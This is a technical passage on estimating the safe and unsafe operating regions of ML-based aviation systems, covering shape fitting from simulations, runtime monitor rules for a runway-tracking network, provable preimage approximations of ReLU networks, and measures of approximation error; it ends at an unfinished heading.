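The next simulation follows the active-learning loop described earlier, with a selection rule of its own. For an input x, the rule treats the outcome y as a normal variable with mean ŷ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and defines the improvement as

I(x) = ε² − min{(y − 0.5)², ε²}, where ε = ασ(x).

The improvement is above zero only when y is within ε of the boundary value, and the constant α sets the width of this band. The software simulates the input with the highest expected improvement. With α = 1, an input with ŷ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.005, while one with ŷ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3 has 0.029. The software would simulate the second input because this rule, like the straddle rule, favours uncertain predictions.

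The rule can place most of the new points near one boundary and few near another. In a five-variable test with two flat boundaries, 72% of the new points near a boundary were near the same one when α was 0.2. Raising α to 1 changed the split to 53% and 47%, but Yuning He warns that too large a value gives poor results overall. Keeping α at 0.2 but making 10% of the choices with a rule that looks for high uncertainty anywhere in the domain gave a split of 55% and 45%. It's unclear how much individual runs differed from these averages, because some of the variances printed in the thesis are impossibly large for a share between 0 and 1.

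### Fitting shapes from a library

The software then collects inputs where the surrogate predicts a value close to 0.5 and looks for a few simple shapes that pass through them. An expert supplies the library of candidate shapes, because physics or the system's design often determines the form of a boundary. For example, orbital mechanics makes a returning spacecraft's landing zone an ellipse. The thesis mostly uses hyperplanes and spheres.

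A good set of shapes S for the boundary points X has a low value of

cost = λ₁A + λ₂B + λ₃/C.

- A is the mean squared distance from the shapes to the nearest boundary points. It is large if a shape runs where there is no boundary.
- B is the mean squared distance from the boundary points to the nearest shape. It is large if the shapes leave part of the boundary uncovered.
- C is the mean squared distance between the shapes. It is small if two shapes describe the same stretch of boundary. A single shape has no such penalty.

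The weights in most of the thesis's examples are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1,000 and λ₃ = 0.007.

The last two terms come from Bayes' rule, P(S|X) ∝ P(X|S) P(S). Yuning He assumes that each boundary point lies on its nearest shape, with a normally distributed error perpendicular to that shape, which makes P(X|S) proportional to exp(−λ₂B). The prior P(S) is proportional to exp(−λ₃/C), which favours shapes that are far apart. The first term is a separate penalty that helps choose the number of shapes.

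To find likely shapes, the software picks a few boundary points at random, passes a shape through them and calculates the cost. It repeats this several times, keeps the best candidate, and goes on to the next shape in the set. If a share w of the boundary points belongs to the shape and the shape takes k points to define, the number of tries needed for a probability p of picking k suitable points at least once is

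N ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − wᵏ).

Fitting a line in a plane takes two points. If each randomly drawn point has probability w = 0.25 of belonging to the line, it takes 108 tries to have probability p = 0.999 of drawing at least one pair in which both points belong to it. Fitting a sphere in five dimensions takes six points, which raises the number of tries to about 28,000.

Repeating this search produces many versions of each shape. The average of their parameters is the estimate, and their spread shows the uncertainty. For a circle, the middle 95% of the radii form an interval for the radius. These intervals may be too narrow because the search keeps only the best candidate from each batch, whereas a strict Bayesian sample would include each candidate in proportion to its probability. The intervals also leave out any error in the surrogate, which supplies the boundary points.

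The table shows the costs for an example whose true boundary is two lines. Each column gives the best set of shapes of a given size.

| Cost | 1 shape | 2 shapes | 3 shapes | 4 shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes far from points (λ₁A) | 3.70 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Points far from shapes (λ₂B) | 65.85 | 2.67 | 2.22 | 1.81 |
| Shapes too similar (λ₃/C) | 0 | 0.09 | 2.56 | 6.25 |
| Total | 69.55 | 3.03 | 5.20 | 8.65 |

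One line can't cover both parts of the boundary. A third line brings the points slightly closer to a shape, but it nearly repeats one of the first two and raises the total the method minimizes. The method correctly selected two lines. It can fit boundaries poorly when the true ones cross or lie close together, because the similarity penalty pushes the fitted shapes apart. With four crossing lines, the estimate of one was poor until Yuning He reduced λ₃ to 0.003. Someone who didn't know the true boundary would have had no obvious reason to make that change.

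### When the library lacks the right shape

The method always returns the best combination from its library, even if no combination is right, and the error can be hard to notice. For example, if the library contained only lines, the least-squares line for the curve x2 = 1 − x1² from the earlier worked example would have a cost of about 2.8 for points far from shapes. The cost in the table was almost the same, 2.67, with correct shapes and noisy points. An engineer who looked only at the cost could mistake a missing curve for noise, even though the line mislabels 5% of the square.

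Plotting the signed distance from each boundary point to the line would reveal the curve, because the points lie above the line in the middle and below it at both ends. Ordinary noise would scatter them on both sides along the whole line. Yuning He describes a similar danger for a boundary that is straight in one area and then bends as some part of the system reaches its limit. Conditions between the straight line and the real boundary can cause severe problems.

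A small unsafe region is hard to estimate even when the library contains its exact shape. In a two-variable test with two circles of radius 0.2, the method used 826 points and estimated one circle well in all 25 attempts, but the other in only five. In five dimensions, with two spheres of radius 0.3 and 1,126 points, it estimated one sphere reasonably well in eight of ten attempts and never did so for the other. It failed altogether when the radius was 0.2, because two such spheres fill only about 0.3% of the five-dimensional cube.

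### Results for the flight-control system

For the IFCS, Yuning He first tested whether a statistical model could predict the outcome of a simulated run from its 11 settings. The model, which combined decision trees with Gaussian processes, was trained on 867 runs and tested on 100 new ones. It misclassified 3 of the 62 failures as safe and 8 of the 38 successes as unsafe. With only 62 failures in the test, the true rate of missed failures could be as high as 13.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

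A second model predicted how long a failing run would last, with an average error of 0.34 seconds. When Yuning He trained a single model on successes and failures together, the average error was 3.7 seconds. The successful runs all had the same length, so including them made the failure times harder to learn.

The boundary study used five of the parameters. To have something to compare the result with, Yuning He ran all 32,768 combinations of eight values for each parameter, of which 7,992 succeeded. The method itself used 6,000 runs, fewer than a fifth as many, and fitted a shape to 485 points near the estimated boundary. The shape had the form

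((w_p − x₀)/φ₁)² + ((w_q − φ₂ − y₀)/φ₃)² = 0.6 − K_lat.

Here w_p and w_q are the controller's gains for roll and pitch, which set how strongly it corrects an error, and K_lat is the stick's sensitivity to sideways movement. The designers fix x₀ and y₀, while the simulations have to determine φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. The thesis gives no units for the gains.

For any fixed K_lat below 0.6, this boundary is an ellipse in w_p and w_q. Its width and height are both proportional to √(0.6 − K_lat), so raising K_lat from 0.2 to 0.5 halves them, and at 0.6 the ellipse shrinks to a point. An engineer can see from the formula that the two gains can't be set without considering the stick's sensitivity, a dependence that separate limits on each parameter would hide.

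The formula describes a bowl-shaped paraboloid, although the thesis calls the surface a sphere. A library of planes and spheres would not contain it. The surface's form came from the system's design, so the experiment shows that simulation can fill in missing numbers, not that the method can discover an unknown form. The thesis plots the fitted surface against the reference but doesn't report the fitted values or an error rate.

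### A formula for collision avoidance

Yuning He, in *MARGInS*, a set of slides about the tool, gives a complete formula for a boundary of ACAS X. ACAS X is the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and its designers intend it to replace TCAS, the system that airliners have long carried. It can't prevent every near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The group simulated encounters to find the conditions in which one may still occur. The formula for the boundary is

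0 = 37.68t − Δz + 0.0024s² + 128.7,

or, after rearranging,

Δz = 128.7 + 37.68t + 0.0024s².

The slides write t as "time" but define none of the variables and give no units. The notation suggests Δz is the vertical separation between the aircraft and s is a speed. Δz is plausibly in feet and t in seconds. The constant, 128.7, would then be close to the 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision, and 37.68 would be in feet per second, or about 2,260 feet per minute, a realistic rate of climb or descent.

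With those units, t = 20 and s = 200 put the boundary at 128.7 + 753.6 + 96 = 978 feet. If greater separation is safer, which the slides don't confirm, 900 feet of separation would be on the unsafe side and 1,100 feet on the safe side. If s should be in feet per second instead, an aircraft flying at 200 knots has s = 338, and the boundary moves to 1,156 feet. Entering 200 would then set the boundary 178 feet too low and could cause a false-safe error relative to the formula.

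An engineer can see from the formula, without running a simulation, that each extra second moves the boundary by 37.68 feet at any speed. The engineer can also see that an increase in speed has a larger effect at higher speeds, since going from 200 to 300 adds 120 feet and going from 300 to 400 adds 168.

The time term has a plus sign, so if t is the time until the aircraft pass each other, the formula requires more separation when the pilots have longer to react. That makes sense if the aircraft are converging vertically at about 38 feet per second, because they lose that much separation every second before they pass, but it makes little sense if both are flying level. The slides don't specify which encounters the simulations included or whether the formula applies to any others. They also report no error rate, uncertainty or number of runs for the formula.

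### The runway centreline tracker

The group's most detailed study of a neural network concerns Autonomous Centerline Tracking, which steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. An industrial partner supplied the system and its trained networks. Each is a feed-forward ReLU network that takes a picture from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer the front wheel. The group ran the whole system in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

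The network isn't a classifier, so the safe and unsafe labels come from complete runs. A run is safe if the aircraft never strays farther from the centreline than a chosen limit. The group varied several conditions:

| What varied | What the group found |
|---|---|
| Starting position and heading | Starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right |
| Time of day | Success was high from about 9 a.m. until early afternoon, then fell sharply |
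| Image brightness and contrast | The tracker was very sensitive to both, and the boundary was curved |
| Position of dirt on the lens | Most positions did little harm, but dirt near the horizon or the front wheel could cause failure |

The size of the safe region depends heavily on the limit. He, Schumann and Yu varied the starting position and heading in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022). Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. The boundary at 40 feet may therefore reflect the choice of limit as much as the network. An authority would need a separate reason for choosing 40 feet, such as the width of the runway.

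The time-of-day result arose because the networks had learned only from pictures taken at 9 a.m. Earlier in the morning the pictures are darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway in front of the camera. The designers therefore know to add training pictures from those times.

He, Yu and colleagues tested the camera faults in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (2021). In the brightness and contrast experiment, each run lasted up to 1,500 pictures. In most failed runs the aircraft veered left and ended on the grass, but in one it ran out of fuel and never moved, which had nothing to do with the camera. If engineers left that run in the data, the surrogate would treat its brightness and contrast as unsafe, and the fitted boundary could bend around a harmless condition. Engineers should check the cause of each failure before fitting a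 shape.

Each simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes because the simulator works in real time. At that speed, the 6,000 runs of the flight-control study would take about 12.5 days on one computer, so the choice of each run matters more here than it did for the IFCS. He and Schumann don't report how many runs they used.

The regions describe the simulated system. X-Plane generates the network's input images, and the dirt in the experiment was a black square ten pixels wide. Real dirt can be blurred or translucent, and a real runway may have worn paint or puddles that the simulator renders differently. Engineers could test whether the estimated boundary holds for a real aircraft by driving one slowly along a runway under a few conditions from each side of the boundary, with a safety driver ready to brake.

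### From regions to monitor rules

He and Schumann turn the regions into rules for R2U2, a program that checks signals from the aircraft once a second. If a rule fails, the aircraft can switch to another network or to a conventional fallback. Their table lists 28 rules, including these:

- The starting position and heading must lie inside the safe region, which an ellipse can approximate.
- The tracker may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
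- When the aircraft is near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing farther right for too long, for example more than 10 seconds.
- If dirt appears where it would endanger network 1, network 2 must take over.
- The system must not switch back and forth too often.

The fourth rule shows why it can help to map a region instead of setting a single limit. Network 1 performed better overall than Network 2 but was more sensitive to dirt, which was dangerous in a few positions. Because dirt is harmless in most positions, shutting the tracker down whenever dirt is detected would cause many false alarms. He, Schumann and Yu instead compare the blocked part of the picture with the map of dangerous positions and calculate a risk value. They don't report how many false alarms this avoids or how many real dangers it misses.

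The operating hours look too long. He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., but their rule allows operation until 2:30 p.m. In its 2021 and 2022 papers, the group reports that good performance ends even earlier, at about 1 p.m. If the drop is as sharp as those papers describe, the rule would make false-safe errors relative to the simulated system for up to an hour and a half each day. The mistake is easy to find because the rule is so simple, and changing one number corrects it.

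Several rules use the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position, which is a less visible weakness. If the network places the aircraft on the centreline when it is near the right edge, the rule about the right edge won't raise an alarm. The choice between networks has the same problem, because He and Schumann prefer network 1 for large positive distances and network 2 for negative ones, and the distance comes from the network in use. The check on the starting position is more independent because it uses the navigation system, and a related rule compares that reading with the network's first estimate. A monitor that made this comparison throughout the run could catch more of the network's errors, if the navigation signal was accurate enough.

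He and Schumann link their analysis to 19 objectives from guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in 2021. The maps of operating conditions and training positions relate to the objective of defining the input space. The simulated runs help to assess the safety of the whole system, and the monitor responds to two objectives on reducing the remaining risk. He and Schumann write that SYSAI can address most of the 19 objectives. However, one objective is to provide quantifiable guarantees of how the network will perform on new inputs. A map of estimated regions doesn't provide these without a limit on its error, and He and Schumann publish neither such a limit nor the coefficients of the ellipse.

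### Later work and outside tests

The group has since used the method to test software that diagnoses faults. *SYSAI for System Health Management* (He and Schumann, 2024) studies a NASA electrical system with batteries, relays and power inverters. The system's simulator can introduce a fault, such as a relay that sticks open, at any time. SYSAI looks for the boundary between faults that the software diagnoses correctly and faults that it misses or confuses with others.

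Timing can cause such a miss if, for example, the software reports a fault only when two signals are low at the same time. If one signal drops and recovers before the other has fallen far enough, the software reports no fault. A boundary based only on the size of the fault would not show this, so He and Schumann also measure how quickly each signal changes and how long the change lasts. *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection* applies the same combination of active learning and Bayesian analysis to the threshold surfaces that such software uses.

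The *MARGInS* slides list further applications, including an F-16 system that prevents collisions with the ground and a neural network that imitates the motion of a Boeing 747. For the 747, the tool looked for the region of conditions in which the network stayed close enough to an accurate simulator. The slides present this region as much clearer than the one from random sampling but give no figures. They also describe the tool as suitable for systems with many parameters, but the thesis's failures with five-dimensional spheres give some reason to doubt this.

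All of these results come from the method's developers and their co-authors, and there seems to be no independent test of the shape-fitting method. A separate team could run one without an aircraft by building simulators with known boundaries, including some small pockets and some shapes outside the library, and letting the developers run the simulators but not see inside them. The team could then use new random inputs to measure how often the fitted formula misclassifies unsafe conditions as safe, and count how many runs the developers needed to reach that error rate.

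## Approximations with mathematical guarantees

Engineers who have a neural network's weights can prove that it assigns the same label to every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested, because the weights give a complete formula for the network's output. Methods that only query a classifier can't rule out a small unsafe region between the inputs they try.

The preimage of a class is the set of inputs in the domain that the network assigns to that class. An inner approximation lies inside the preimage, so the network assigns the class to every input in it. An outer approximation contains the preimage, so the network assigns the class to no input outside it. An inner approximation of the "safe" class can raise false alarms but makes no false-safe errors relative to the classifier. The chords in the unit-square example formed an inner approximation for a classifier with a one-line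 formula, which a network doesn't have.

The exact preimage of a ReLU network is a union of polytopes (flat-sided regions). *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) states that computing it is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Because the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network, engineers usually compute inner and outer approximations instead.

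### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which both lie between 0 and 1. It computes

z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2,

s = 0.5 − ReLU(z1) + 0.5 ReLU(z2),

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), and labels the input "safe" if s is at least 0.

Both z1 and z2 range from −1 to 1, so each unit is on for some inputs and off for others. This switching puts bends in the boundary. The remedy is to trap each ReLU between two straight lines. If z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

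αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and here it is (z + 1)/2.

Proving that an input is safe takes a lower bound on s. The first unit enters the formula with a minus sign, so the engineer replaces it with its upper line, (z1 + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2)/2. The second enters with a plus sign, so the engineer uses its lower line, which is 0 if α = 0. The result is

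s ≥ 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/2.

The right side is at least 0 whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 1, so the network labels every input in that half-plane safe. Proving this takes no queries. The bound is conservative, because the network also labels some inputs outside the half-plane safe, such as (1, 0.5), where the score is 0.25.

Swapping the lines gives an outer approximation. With α = 1 for the first unit and the upper line for the second,

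s ≤ 1.75 − 0.75x1 − 1.25x2,

which is negative when 3x1 + 5x2 is greater than 7. The network labels everything in that corner unsafe. So far the engineer knows that 50% of the square is certainly safe by the network's labels and 3.3% certainly unsafe, while the rest is undecided. The true safe share is 89.6%.

In a deeper network, software makes the same substitutions layer by layer, from the output back to the inputs. If there are several classes, it separately bounds the difference between the chosen class's score and each other class's score. Each bound gives one linear condition, and the inputs that meet all of these conditions form a polytope.

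### Splitting the domain

The bounds are loose because each line must cover a wide range of z. Splitting the domain narrows these ranges. In the lower half of the square, where x2 ≤ 0.5, z1 reaches only 0.5 and its upper line drops to (x1 + x2)/3. The lower bound on s becomes 0.5 − (x1 + x2)/3, which is never negative there, so the whole lower half is safe. In the upper half, the proven condition improves to x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25.

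A second cut, at x1 = 0.5, divides the upper half into two quarters. In the left quarter, the second unit is always off, and the new bounds prove the whole quarter safe. In the right quarter, the first unit is always on, so only the second unit still needs approximating. A last cut along x1 = x2, where the second unit switches on, removes the remaining error.

| Pieces | Area proven safe | Share of the true safe region |
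|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 84% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 98% |
| 4 | 89.6% | 100% |

The last column is the coverage. For an outer approximation, coverage is above 100%, and the aim is to bring it down.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) turned this combination of bounding and splitting into an algorithm for inner approximations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, added outer approximations and better ways to choose the cuts. PREMAP works as follows:

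1. Bound the network over the whole domain, which gives a first polytope.
2. Adjust the α of every unit that can switch, so that the polytope grows as large as possible.
3. Use random points to estimate how much of the class each piece of the domain still misses, and pick the piece that misses most.
4. Cut that piece in two, either halfway along one input variable or where a hidden unit switches on.
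5. Bound the network again on both halves, and repeat from step 3 until coverage reaches a target or the allotted number of rounds runs out.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a cut never shrinks the total region, so a user can stop at any point and keep a valid result. The random points only guide the search and help estimate the coverage. An unrepresentative sample will make the reported coverage somewhat inaccurate, but every polytope will still be correct.

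PREMAP chooses which variable to cut by scoring how close the random points come to meeting the conditions after each possible cut. Simply choosing the cut that adds the most volume often fails early in the search, because the polytope is empty whichever variable the software cuts and every option scores zero. Across three control tasks, PREMAP's scoring reduced the number of polytopes by an average of 44% and the running time by 51%.

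### Results on aircraft and control networks

Zhang and colleagues tested inner approximations on networks with two to eight inputs. One network chooses among four parking spaces from a car's position. VCAS, a set of nine small networks, advises an aircraft on vertical maneuvers to avoid an intruding aircraft. The other three networks balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft on the moon, and steer an aircraft into formation behind another.

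| Task | Hidden units | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average of four spaces) | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VCAS (average of nine networks) | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Moon landing | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Formation flying | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes per parking space, producing 13 polytopes on average, and 106 minutes per VCAS network, producing 131 on average. It couldn't handle the other three networks. Giving up the last 5% to 10% of coverage made the computation hundreds or thousands of times faster and the result much shorter.

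The last three rows have a lower target, 75%, and each covers only part of the possible conditions. For the cart-pole, widening the range of the pole's angular velocity from one unit to two raised the number of polytopes from 25 to 66. Higher coverage also requires many more polytopes. When Marzari and colleagues ran PREMAP on the formation task with a target of 90%, it produced 1,002 polytopes but reached only 78.7%. That is about 300 more polytopes than in the table, for a gain of less than four percentage points.

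Partial coverage can support a useful statement. In one VCAS scenario, the intruder is below and descending while the aircraft itself climbs, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP used six polytopes and took 5.6 seconds to prove that the network gives this advice in at least 90% of the scenario. The proof does not cover the rest, where the network may well give the same advice. The 90% is measured by volume, so it counts every combination of altitude, climb rate and time equally, regardless of how often each occurs in flight.

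Ordinary verification checks only whether the network gives one label throughout a region. For one cart-pole region, a leading verifier took 6.9 seconds to determine that it did not, a result that gave little information about where the label held. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes covering about 95% of the inputs in the region that received the label. Developers can also use such polytopes during training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds an approximate enumeration of this kind into the training of networks that serve as safety certificates, so the training needs fewer rounds of verification.

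### What fails on larger networks

Cutting along input variables works poorly for images because there are hundreds of pixels to try and each trial uses a lot of memory, so PREMAP has to cut where hidden units switch instead. Hidden-unit cuts are less efficient when both options are available. On a small part of the formation task, they needed 226 polytopes to reach the target, while input cuts needed 2.

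Zhang and colleagues tried hidden-unit cuts on a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units. They let the pixels in a small patch of one image take any values, kept all other pixels fixed, and looked for the patch patterns for which the classifier still labels the digit correctly.

| Patch | Polytopes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, centre | 1 | 100% |
| 4 × 4, centre | 678 | 43% |
| 7 × 7, corner | 7 | 86% |
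| 8 × 7, corner | 954 | 21% |

Performance drops abruptly as the patch grows. At the centre, a single polytope handles nine free pixels, but with sixteen, hundreds of polytopes fail to reach half coverage. A larger patch lets more units switch, and each switching unit loosens the bounds.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the method as PREMAP2. It prioritizes cuts at units whose straight-line bounds are loosest, while the original prioritizes cuts that divide the random points evenly. After each cut, it also tightens the ranges in earlier layers and draws new random points if a piece has too few left. In tests on traffic-sign pictures with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, a run succeeded if the inner approximation reached 90% coverage within ten minutes. The success rate rose from 50% to 85% for a fully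 connected network and from 36% to 70% for a convolutional network, the type that engineers normally use for images.

This is a big improvement, but on a small problem in which at most 36 of the 1,024 pixels could vary. Even so, 30% of the cases on the convolutional network ran out of time. That network has only four layers with weights, but the first alone has 28,800 units that might switch. A change of light on a runway alters nearly every pixel in the camera's picture, far more than any of these tests allowed.

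Outer approximations look much easier, since 94% of them reached their target, but many were trivial. Few patches change the label of a traffic sign, so the set of all possible patches was often within 10% of the preimage before the software did anything.

Both kinds of approximation are useful together when the class covers only part of the domain. Björklund and colleagues used a two-input network that separates familiar data from outliers. PREMAP2 took under ten seconds on an ordinary processor to find one region where the network never classifies an input as an outlier and another where it always does, leaving only the band between them undecided. PREMAP2 also lets the user weight inputs, so that coverage can reflect how often conditions occur or how dangerous they are.

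### Growing a region from one input

PREMAP starts with the whole domain and cuts it up. The Space Explanations method of Labbaf and colleagues starts with a single input, such as one patient's record, and enlarges it into a region where the label can't change. It relies on Craig interpolation, a result in logic from 1957. If two statements A and B can't both be true, a Craig interpolant is a statement I with three properties:

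- A implies I.
- I and B can't both be true.
- I uses only variables that appear in both A and B.

Here, A fixes every input variable at its value in the record. B describes the network and requires its output to differ from the class the network gives the record, so A and B contradict each other. They share only the input variables, so the interpolant is a condition on the inputs alone, and every input that meets it receives the same class as the record.

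The two-unit network shows how the interpolant is derived. The input (0.2, 0.3) has a score of 0.5, and an unsafe label requires a negative score. Since the second unit can only raise the score, a negative score requires the first unit's output to exceed 0.5, and therefore x1 + x2 > 1.5. But the sum at this input is 0.5. The contradiction depends only on the sum, so x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 is an interpolant. This inequality alone covers 98% of the true safe region, as much as PREMAP's approach covered with three pieces.

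Earlier methods with mathematical guarantees give each variable its own interval and widen the intervals one at a time. Starting from the same input, widening x1 first and then x2 gives the rule x2 ≤ 0.667, which covers 74% of the safe region. The opposite order gives x1 ≤ 0.5, which covers 56%. Neither rule captures how x1 and x2 can compensate for each other. However, the interpolant excludes some points that intervals can cover, such as (1, 0.6), which satisfies the first rule but has coordinates that add up to 1.6.

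Labbaf and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 facts about a patient. They computed explanations for 303 patients. The interval method freed 79% of the variables from their original values, with an average of 40 solver calls and 0.53 seconds per patient. Interpolation freed all of them with one call and 0.04 seconds. Neither kind of region contained the other. Starting interpolation from the interval region produced a strictly larger region than the intervals, but took 2.53 seconds in total.

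The other two benchmarks were an obesity classifier, with 15 inputs and three hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units, and a digit classifier, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units. Interpolation took about 0.3 and 10 seconds per example, respectively. The user must also choose how far the interpolant should reach. The most conservative setting returned only the original point on all three benchmarks, a correct but useless explanation. The least conservative setting needed an average of 67,331 inequalities per digit, compared with 209 for the intermediate settings.

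Depth is the main obstacle. The running time rose steeply as Labbaf and colleagues went from one hidden layer to four, because the solver had to consider both states of every unit. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to help the solver. The solver can first try the state each unit has at the original input, which usually saves time without weakening the result. The user can also fix some units in that state, as long as the explanation includes the condition that keeps them there.

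Fixing units shrinks the region. In the two-unit network, both units are off at (0.2, 0.3), and fixing both adds the conditions x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2. The proof becomes trivial, but the region shrinks from 87.5% of the square to 25%. Kolárik and colleagues therefore look for a nearby input with a different label and do not fix the units that switch on the way to it, because those units shape the boundary there. Their experiments include networks with up to 14 layers.

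### Proof and readability

A region can be provably correct but impossible for a person to check. Each polytope for the formation-flying network has six linear conditions, each with eight weights and a threshold. Adding a lower and an upper limit for each of the eight inputs brings the total to 70 numbers per polytope. The 677 polytopes therefore take about 47,000 numbers to write down, and 1,002 polytopes take about 70,000, which is roughly the number of weights and thresholds in the network itself.

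Interpolants are often long too. Labbaf and colleagues could shorten them by removing every inequality that the proof didn't need, which also enlarges the region. For the heart-attack network, this reduced one type of formula from 51 inequalities to about 4 and took 17 seconds per patient. On the other two benchmarks, the full reduction didn't finish within the two-hour limit. The 2026 method speeds up the computation, but Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations "remain large and complex".

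Plots of two variables at a time help if the reader knows whether they show a slice or a projection. A slice holds the other variables at one patient's values and shows exactly where the label is certain for that patient. A projection marks a point if the label is certain for at least one setting of the other variables, so it does not guarantee the label for every setting. Some of the projected regions for the heart-attack network filled the whole plot, although the explanations behind them covered only part of the input space.

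Accepting a small error is another way to get a shorter description. Marzari and colleagues use many shallow decision trees to propose boxes and keep a box only if random tests inside it find no wrong labels, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. On the formation task, 136 boxes reached 90% coverage in 66 seconds, with a measured error of 0.3%. On VCAS, their method was about 12 seconds faster than PREMAP but needed the same number of pieces, 15. For a small network, saving 12 seconds doesn't justify giving up the proof, particularly since any wrong labels inside a "safe" box are false-safe errors.

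It seems better to separate the rule that people read from its proof. An engineer can fit a simple shape with the methods of the earlier sections, then use a verifier to check whether the network gives the same label everywhere inside it. The verifier may have to cut the domain into thousands of pieces, but nobody has to read them. In the two-unit network, the rule x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 is still a single line even if its proof takes many cuts. If the verifier finds an input with the wrong label, the engineer can add it to the data and refit, or shrink the shape. If the verifier runs out of time or no simple shape covers enough of the class, the engineer has to choose between a rule with more pieces and one with more false alarms.

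### What the proof covers

All of these proofs establish only which labels the classifier assigns, not whether those labels are right. In the runway example, an engineer could correctly prove that the classifier labels every speed up to 155 knots safe, even though the aircraft overruns the runway above 150.

The heart-attack network is a less artificial example. For some patients, the explanation linked the high-risk label to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues present this relation as realistic, but doctors usually worry about high blood pressure. The relation might be genuine, since a failing heart can lower blood pressure, or it might be an accident of a small dataset. The proof establishes that the network behaves this way, but a cardiologist and data from more patients would be needed to judge whether it should. Readable regions are useful because they make it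 possible to notice a strange relation that nobody would spot among 47,000 numbers.

A proof also applies only to the exact weights analysed, so the engineer must redo the proof after retraining the network. Even with the same weights, the software on the aircraft may differ slightly from the network in the proof, because computers round every result. Kolárik and colleagues treat the network's arithmetic as exact, and they say that sound proofs are much harder to obtain with rounding included. Close to the boundary, a rounding error could flip a label inside the proven region. The engineer can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger condition. If the two-unit network's rounding error is always below 0.01, requiring s ≥ 0.01 instead of s ≥ 0 changes the rule from x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 to x1 + x2 ≤ 1.49.

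## Measuring the errors and setting a safety margin

Fidelity is a poor main measure of an approximation because it combines errors that have very different consequences. Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 10,000 landings unsafe. A rule that labels every landing safe agrees with the classifier 99% of the time but misses all 100 unsafe landings. A cautious rule that flags all 100 but also raises 400 false alarms agrees only 96% of the time, so choosing by fidelity would favor the rule that never gives a warning.

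### Separate measures for separate errors

Let h be the approximation's label for a random input and c the classifier's label. Then

fidelity = P(h = c)

false-safe rate = P(h = safe | c = unsafe)

false-alarm rate = P(h = unsafe | c = safe)

where P is the probability under a stated distribution of inputs and the vertical bar means "given that". If the classifier labels a share u of inputs unsafe,

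1 − fidelity = u × false-safe rate + (1 − u) × false-alarm rate.

In the landing example, u is 1%, so the false-safe rate has little effect on fidelity. To measure errors against the real system instead, an engineer replaces c with the actual outcome.

An error rate also needs a stated denominator. A rule that misses 10 of the 100 unsafe landings makes false-safe errors on 10% of unsafe landings but on only 0.1% of all landings. The percentages of the unit square in earlier sections were shares of all inputs, while the rates defined here are shares of one class.

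These rates all change with the input distribution, but the surface distance described below does not. The least-squares line from the unit-square example has 95% fidelity overall but only 80% in the corner where x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is below 0.4, and every error in that corner is false-safe. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a similar effect for local explanations. A simple copy agreed with its model much less closely near the input it was meant to explain than across the wider neighbourhood, because most of the sampled inputs lay farther away.

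A claim about a system in service is naturally based on the operational profile, which gives the probability of meeting each input in use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up these probabilities over all the inputs that a network gets wrong to get the probability of failure on demand, a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Engineers seldom know the profile well for rare conditions, so they should report the error rates in those conditions separately.

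The average distance between the two surfaces doesn't depend on how often each condition occurs. With points b spread evenly over the classifier's boundary B and points s over the fitted surface S, it is

The error is the average of two quantities, the mean distance from each point b in B to the nearest point of S and the mean distance from each point s in S to the nearest point of B.

The formula needs both directions because S can follow one part of B perfectly and still leave out a separate unsafe region. The mean distance from S to B is then zero, and only the mean distance from B to S reflects the omission. In the runway example, the classifier's limit of 156 knots and the rule's limit of 153 are 3 knots apart, which a pilot can judge more easily than a percentage. But a surface that is 1 knot off along 99% of the boundary and 50 knots off along the rest has an average distance of only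 about 1.5 knots. The average also doesn't show which side of the boundary the errors fall on, so engineers should report the largest gap on the false-safe side as well.

### How two errors combine

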